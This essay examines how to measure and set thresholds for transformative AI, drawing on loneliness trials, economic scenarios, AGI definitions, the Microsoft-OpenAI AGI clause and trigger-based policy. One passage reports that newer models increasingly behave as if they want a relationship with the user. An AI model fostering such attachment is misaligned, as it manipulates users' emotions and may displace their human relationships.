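OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest trials in 2025. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or in one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions seemed to help at first, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

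The most widely reported finding was that people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

Experiments that did include such a comparison have produced conflicting results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. A trial that splits 183 people into two equal groups can reliably detect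 only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so smaller benefits or harms remain possible.

The results may also differ because De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured how people felt soon after a conversation. A chatbot could make someone less lonely on many evenings without changing how many friends they have a year later, and nobody has run a trial long enough to find out.

Even a long trial of this kind could miss important effects on people outside it. If a woman starts confiding in an AI instead of her friend, for example, the friend loses a confidante too. Researchers could measure such effects by giving access to everyone in some schools or workplaces and no one in others.

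### Does AI replace people?

Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of severe loneliness after adjustment for other factors, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais*. For example, if 25% of those who didn't use AI this way were severely lonely, about 36% of companion users would be. The researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI or AI makes them lonelier. Companion use was more common among those with online-only friends (42%) than among those without (26%), but about 93% of all respondents had at least one friend they mainly saw in person.

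Users mostly report little effect on their relationships with other people. In the Pew survey, 72% of chatbot users said chatbots neither helped nor hurt these relationships, 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts in an online community for people with AI companions, found that only 1.1% explicitly described replacing a human relationship. But most of the writers were single or didn't mention a partner. Someone who stops looking for a partner because of an AI has no relationship to replace, and may never think of the AI as a substitute. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of similar communities, acknowledges that users' accounts can't establish whether AI displaces human relationships.

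Time-use diaries would provide better evidence, since they record what people did each day and who was with them. They would need a separate code for conversations with AI, which otherwise tend to be recorded as general computer use. Researchers would also have to account for a decline in time with friends that began long before chatbots. In American diaries, that time fell from about an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Nightingale, in *16% of Americans spend NO TIME with their friends*, reports a Gallup finding that the share of Americans who spend no time with friends in a typical week doubled between 2004 and 2025.

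Marriage rates are less useful because they change slowly and depend on housing costs, education and many other factors. Life satisfaction might not change much either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, LEAP's forecasters expected the world average to stay close to its current 5.4 out of 10 until 2040, even if AI advances rapidly.

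The most relevant existing question is probably from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study that has asked respondents to name the people they discuss important matters with. Trends in the answers can be unreliable, however. The share who named nobody appeared to rise from about 10% in 1985 to nearly 25% in 2004, but the sociologist Claude Fischer argued that the change was largely caused by how the survey was conducted.

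To identify AI's effect on human relationships, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and check whether those who talk to AI more go on to spend less time with other people. Sudden changes to AI products could also provide evidence. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* describes users whose relationships with AI suffered when companies imposed safety restrictions. If such users then spent more time with friends, their AI use had probably been replacing some of that time.

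### Thresholds and honest answers

LEAP's 15% and 30% are forecasts, and neither would make a good threshold by itself. Thirty per cent of adults might chat briefly with an AI every day and still take every serious problem to a person. Better measures would be the share of adults who name an AI among those they confide in and the share who name an AI but no human. If the second share reached 10%, an arbitrary cutoff, while time spent with other people fell faster than its earlier trend, that would be strong evidence of a profound change.

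Another useful indicator would be how hard the change is to reverse. In the Elon centre's survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss personal conversations with AI a lot if they lost them, while 36% said they wouldn't miss them at all. The first group is about 6% of American adults who use the internet.

All these measures depend on people admitting what they do. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help. Some users may therefore be too embarrassed to say they use them. If 8% of adults have an AI companion and half of them admit it, a survey will show 4%. If the embarrassment disappeared, that figure would double even if nobody changed their behaviour.

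A list experiment can reduce this problem. Researchers show half the respondents a list of four ordinary activities and ask only how many they do. The other half see the same list plus "talking to an AI for companionship". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.2, about 10% of people talk to an AI for companionship, though no respondent has had to admit it. The method needs large samples. Even with 2,500 people in each half and a standard deviation of one activity, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, too wide to tell 6% from 10%.

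The meaning of "companionship" may also change. The paper on the British survey tested 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they increasingly behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user. People who are used to such models may stop calling a warm daily conversation "companionship", so the reported share could fall even as the habit spreads. Pollsters could avoid this by asking about specific behaviour, such as whether someone told an AI about a personal problem last week before telling any person.

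## Why thresholds are hard to agree and how they have been set

People can disagree about thresholds even when they agree on all the data. For example, better surveys could show how many people confide in an AI, but not how many would have to do so before AI counted as transformative. Economic scenarios show this kind of disagreement clearly because every number in them is known.

### Three scenarios for 2030

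Korinek and colleagues make assumptions about how much work AI will perform and automate by 2030, how much faster it will make each task, and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs. Their model uses these assumptions to calculate the state of the American economy at the start of 2030.

| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
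| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Wages in other occupations rise sharply because the economy is larger and AI can't do those jobs. Workers as a whole earn about as much as they would have without AI, so nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital.

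This sounds transformative, but the scenario passes only some of the thresholds proposed so far.

| Threshold | Level required | Extreme scenario | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment that Amodei warned of | 10–20% | 11.9% | Yes |
| Rise in unemployment during steady growth | 3 points | 8.1 points | Yes |
| Growth in the developed world (Nadella) | 5% | 15.4%, US only | Probably |
| World growth (Nadella, Mann) | 10% | 15.4%, US only | Unknown |
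| Growth that marks Nordhaus's singularity | 20% | 15.4% | No |
| World growth (Davidson) | 30% | 15.4%, US only | No |
| Capital share at that point in Nordhaus's simulation | 80% | 55% | No |
| AI can do the tasks that earn most wages (Karnofsky) | Over 50% | AI affects 50% | Unclear |
| AI can pass for a person in jobs that earn half of all pay (Mann) | 50% | Not modelled | Unknown |

Two of these thresholds concern world output and one concerns the developed world, but the scenario covers only the United States. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the rest of the world grew at 3%, world growth would be about 6%. For world growth to reach 10%, other countries would have to grow at about 8%, and whether they do depends on how fast AI spreads abroad.

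The thresholds from Karnofsky and Mann concern what AI can do, which the model doesn't measure directly. The closest quantity is the share of labour tasks that AI affects, which is exactly 50% in the extreme scenario. But Karnofsky requires AI to do more than half of the tasks, and to do them unaided. Mann's test applies to whole jobs, which the model doesn't represent.

The modest scenario passes none of the thresholds. The substantial scenario passes only Nadella's lower growth threshold, and only if other rich countries grow as fast as the United States. But its growth rate of 5.4% is higher than the 4.7% of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labour share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the substantial scenario's impact as greater than that of the internet or the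 railway, and the modest scenario's as similar to the internet's. Someone who uses Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, with electricity as the model, could reasonably call the substantial scenario transformative.

The American public's expectations are closest to the substantial scenario. When Korinek and colleagues ran survey respondents' answers through the model, the median result was GDP growth of 5.3% and unemployment of 4.6%. But the answers varied widely, and about a quarter implied growth of 10% or more.

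### Why people choose different thresholds

Some of the disagreement is about what will happen. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports forecasts that AI would add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Better evidence should narrow that range, but people would still choose different thresholds because they care about different things and would make different mistakes.

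People disagree about thresholds partly because they disagree about which changes matter. Growth, for example, is a poor guide to who benefits. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) describes a model by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. Growth is similar in the extreme scenario, so a growth threshold would barely distinguish the two, but the average wage there is almost 10% higher than it would have been without AI.

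Unemployment has the opposite problem, because it can vary widely even when the AI is the same. If wages in the extreme scenario adjusted immediately, total unemployment would be only 3.1%, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, unemployment would be 15.2% and cognitive wages would be slightly higher than without AI. Whether unemployment crossed a 10% threshold would therefore depend on how quickly wages adjusted.

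Someone who cares mainly about power would look at decisions delegated to AI, and someone who cares about daily life might look at friendships, but the scenarios include neither. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 57.5% of LEAP's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. A forecaster can hold both views, and the choice of indicator depends on how much weight each effect deserves.

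The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline applies to human performance as well as to the body of work. If professionals use AI to improve, a test of whether AI can beat them becomes harder every year, even if its wording stays the same.

Changes are easy to attribute to AI in a model because economists can run the same economy with and without it. Statisticians observe only one economy, so if GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, they won't be able to observe the difference directly. A mild recession could more than cancel it. Korinek and colleagues leave recessions out of their model, so AI causes all of the 11.9% unemployment in it. If actual unemployment reached 11.9%, people would disagree about the cause.

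The choice is harder because the three scenarios start from the same readings in 2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. The model's growth curves imply that at the start of 2028 AI performs about 2% of labour tasks in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. An estimate of 4% that could be wrong by a factor of two would be consistent with all three. Anyone who waits for a clear signal in GDP may therefore have little time to respond.

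People who expect AI capability to advance quickly may still disagree about how soon it will be adopted. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists the premises behind warnings of mass job losses, including that AI will be able to do most white-collar tasks within a decade and that employers will adopt it quickly. Someone who accepts the first premise but doubts the second has good reason to prefer a threshold based on use.

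Finally, people differ about whether it is worse to declare a transformation too early or too late. Suppose a false alarm costs $C_f$ and a missed transformation costs $C_m$, and $p$ is the probability that a transformation is under way. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_f$ and waiting has one of $p\,C_m$, so it makes sense to act when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If declaring a transformation too early is as harmful as missing one, the probability that it has happened must exceed 50% to justify a declaration. If missing one is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 25%. An alarm like the one in the earlier example, which raises the probability from 5% to 32%, should then persuade an observer who considers a miss three times as harmful, but not one who considers the mistakes equally harmful, even though they interpret the alarm identically. The mistakes also affect different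 people. A worker who might lose her job has more to fear from a late declaration, while a taxpayer may worry more about paying for an early one.

### Questions with written rules

Forecasters can't leave these disagreements open, because someone eventually has to decide who was right. They therefore write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. For economic growth, the rules need to name the country, the period, the statistical agency and which revision of its figures counts. "Will AI cause explosive growth?" is impossible to settle, but "Will the official annual estimate show that American real GDP grew by at least 10% in 2030?" is fairly easy. However, the second question doesn't mention AI, so an answer of yes wouldn't show that AI caused the growth.

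Precise criteria can also become outdated. A long-running Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to complete four tasks, including solving SAT mathematics problems, exploring the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and passing a Turing test like that of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. The system's training data must include no more than nine SAT exams, which is very hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet. The question could therefore stay open long after AI has surpassed the level its writers had in mind.

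The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this by asking when a majority of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. Its definition, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), has two conditions:

- A commercially available system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, with people's performance in 2025 as the standard.
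- Running the system costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Fixing the human standard at 2025 keeps the test from becoming harder as people improve. But the word "every" means that AI fails the test if it falls short in a single occupation. In the extreme scenario, AI affects about 80% of cognitive work, so it can't reach 90% in all cognitive occupations. An economy with 15% growth and 12% unemployment might therefore not have AGI in this sense. The cost condition, by contrast, makes the test easier to pass, because a system that cost four times as much as a person could qualify even though few employers would want to replace anyone with it.

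The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the possibility that it never happens this century. Combining the medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (The calculation is approximate because these are medians of separate answers.)

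A panel vote lets people apply the spirit of a definition to cases that nobody foresaw, and it doesn't depend on one benchmark remaining useful for decades. But panellists can't test an AI system in hundreds of occupations, so they will rely partly on impressions. New members could change the majority without any change in AI. Forecasters are also predicting what panellists will believe, which may lag behind what AI can do.

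The definition makes a large difference to such votes. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and a majority expected it within five years. The sample was small and answered five months after the LEAP panel, so it doesn't show how LEAP's members would vote. But the Cybernews definition doesn't require AI to beat nearly all professionals in every office job, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

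### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has found that wording has an even stronger effect. It asks some participants when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks others when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, the question about tasks includes an instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

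*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which presents the 2023 survey, gives a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the next survey, from December 2024, put the dates at 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for occupations. That reduces the difference to 56 years, which is still far more than the 19 years by which researchers' median date for all tasks moved earlier between 2016 and 2024, from 2061 to 2042. A journalist who compared an old answer about tasks with a new one about occupations would conclude that researchers had become much more pessimistic about AI progress, when they had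 actually become more optimistic.

The survey's organisers are unsure why the gap is so large. Respondents may think of a task as something short and self-contained, and leave out the parts of a job that connect one task to the next. The occupation question also follows others about specific jobs, which may remind people of work that is hard to automate. On either explanation, many respondents seem to see a job as more than a list of tasks. If those respondents are right, indicators based on O*NET tasks may overstate how close AI is to replacing workers.

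These dates aren't directly comparable with LEAP's. AI Impacts' question covers physical tasks and requires AI to be cheaper than people, so it seems harder to satisfy than LEAP's definition of AGI, but its median date is 2042, earlier than LEAP's 2050. AI Impacts also surveyed a different group, researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and only about 10% of those invited responded. LEAP's panellists also had to predict when most of their colleagues would be convinced.

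### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI tied large sums of money to an AGI threshold and later dropped the threshold. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and under their agreement it would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the definition changed. OpenAI's charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is hard to apply in a contract because it leaves open how to count work, who would compare AI with people, and whether AI has to do the work or only be able to do it.

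In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed that AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to The Information. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this financial test was in addition to the requirement to outperform people, and OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

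Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of what AI can do. A company could earn $100 billion over time from advertising on an ordinary chatbot. Another company could build AI that did most office work but might earn little because competitors sold similar systems cheaply. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so the companies could still have disagreed about profit forecasts.

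The companies also had opposite interests, because declaring AGI early could have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, while Microsoft gained from a late declaration. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) said that the companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. The panel reduced the conflict of interest, and the fixed dates limited how much depended on its decision.

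On 27 April 2026 the companies removed the link altogether. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but other companies can now get one too. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that there is no longer a panel to recognise AGI and that OpenAI no longer has to announce it.

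When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Such a remark could have led to a dispute worth billions under the earlier agreements, but it does not affect what either company owes the other under the new one.

The companies had many lawyers and direct access to the technology, yet they ended up preferring calendar dates. This doesn't prove that a workable definition was impossible, because they had several reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. But a government writing a law about transformative AI would have less information than they did and more people to satisfy.

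### One threshold, an index or several levels

A single threshold is easy to explain and hard to reinterpret afterwards. Its main weakness is that one number can miss a large change, as the growth rate did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. It can also separate cases that are practically the same, such as economies growing at 9.9% and 10.1%.

A threshold is more reliable if it requires two unusual changes together. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower the labour share. This would break the "Kaldor facts", long-run regularities that include fairly steady growth and a fairly stable labour share. A recession could raise unemployment, and an oil boom could raise growth, but few events other than automation would produce years of very high growth and a steep fall in the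 labour share across a large economy. The drawback is later detection, because both changes have to appear.

A composite index combines several indicators into one score. An analyst could, for example, score growth as 0 at 2% and 100 at 10%, the capital share as 0 at 40% and 100 at 80%, and unemployment as 0 at 3.8% and 100 at 10%. The average of the three scores would be about 3 in the modest scenario, 22 in the substantial one and 112 in the extreme one.

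The index separates the scenarios well, but it depends on choices that have little to do with AI. Capping each indicator at 100 lowers the extreme scenario's score from 112 to 79, so if the threshold for transformation is 100, the cap determines whether that scenario counts as transformative. The average also hides what has changed. An economy with 10% growth and one with 10% unemployment both score 33 if nothing else is unusual, but they need very different policies. Publishing the separate scores helps, though readers tend to remember the total.

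Graded levels let people agree on how much has changed without agreeing on what "transformative" means. LEAP uses forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, LEAP's experts give AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

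The experts' forecast therefore gives a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, and a 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture by then. Whether that counts as expecting transformative AI depends on the definition, and reporting the probability for each level avoids having to choose a definition.

However, the scale relies on historical comparisons and has no measured value at which a technology moves from level 8 to level 9. Levels tied to statistics would be easier to check. For example, a government could recognise one level when growth exceeded 5% for three years and the labour share fell by four percentage points, and a higher one when growth exceeded 10% and the labour share fell by ten points. These figures are arbitrary, but a mistake at one of several boundaries would matter less than a mistake at a single yes-or-no threshold.

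Graded levels seem the best way to describe change, especially when shown with the underlying indicators. Policies and contracts still need a precise rule for each level, because someone has to decide whether to pay.

### Gaming the target

Once money or prestige depends on an indicator, people have reason to change the number without changing what it measures. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In France, for example, many labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, and unusually many firms have 49.

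A tax on firms that automate more than 30% of their work could have a similar effect. A firm could have an employee approve each of the AI's answers and report the work as augmentation, even if the employee approves nearly everything. It could also buy the finished work from a supplier abroad, so that its own records showed no automation.

AI companies might game an indicator to exaggerate progress when they are raising money, or to play it down if stronger systems would bring stricter rules. They could also try to sway an expert panel by lobbying its members or influencing who joins it.

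Using several indicators makes manipulation harder, particularly if they come from separate sources such as payroll records, tax returns and electricity meters. An independent agency should also be able to audit company logs and change the test items without notice. But it should not be able to change the threshold without notice, because officials could then also manipulate the result.

### Policies that depend on an indicator

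A government could pass a law now that takes effect only if AI causes large changes. This would save time, which matters if most of the difference between the scenarios appears in two years. It might also be easier to agree on help for displaced workers before anyone knows who they will be.

A law that triggers a policy automatically would have to specify who publishes the indicator, how long it must stay above the threshold, what happens then and when the policy ends. Many economic measures are slow to show a change. The committee that dates American recessions, for example, did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Unemployment figures are published monthly, so they suit an automatic rule better than GDP or the labour share, which statisticians revise repeatedly.

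The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule in 2019 for sending payments to households during a recession. It applies when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The rule fits past American recessions very well, but in the summer of 2024 it signalled a recession that did not happen. Part of the rise in unemployment came from new people looking for work rather than from layoffs. A rule for AI would have to be based on even less history.

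A moving baseline can make a policy end too soon. In the United States, states must pay extra weeks of unemployment benefits if the share of insured workers receiving benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. Unemployment stayed high for so long after the 2008 financial crisis that states were at risk of no longer meeting the second condition, which would have ended the payments, so Congress temporarily allowed them to compare with a third year. If AI kept unemployment near 12% for several years, that level would eventually become the baseline. An AI policy should probably use a fixed baseline, such as the average before 2026.

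The policy's size also has to vary by scenario. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in the extreme scenario, keeping cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI would take about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Applying the same method to their other results gives about 1.6% in the substantial scenario and 0.1% in the modest one. A payment designed for one scenario would be far too large or too small in the others, so support should increase in steps.

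Paying to support workers could be difficult even in a much richer country. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. A programme funded only by payroll taxes would therefore face far more claims without much more revenue. In another version of the model, with scarcer capital and more disruptive AI, GDP is only 7.2% higher than without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of that gain.

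Different policies also need different indicators. Unemployment is a sensible trigger for income support, which can help people after they lose their jobs. It would be a poor trigger for rules on dangerous AI systems, because such systems could cause harm while employment was still normal. Those rules would have to depend on what AI can do, and limits on automated decisions would depend on how many important decisions people have delegated to AI. A single official declaration that AI had become transformative would come too late for some of these policies and too early for others.
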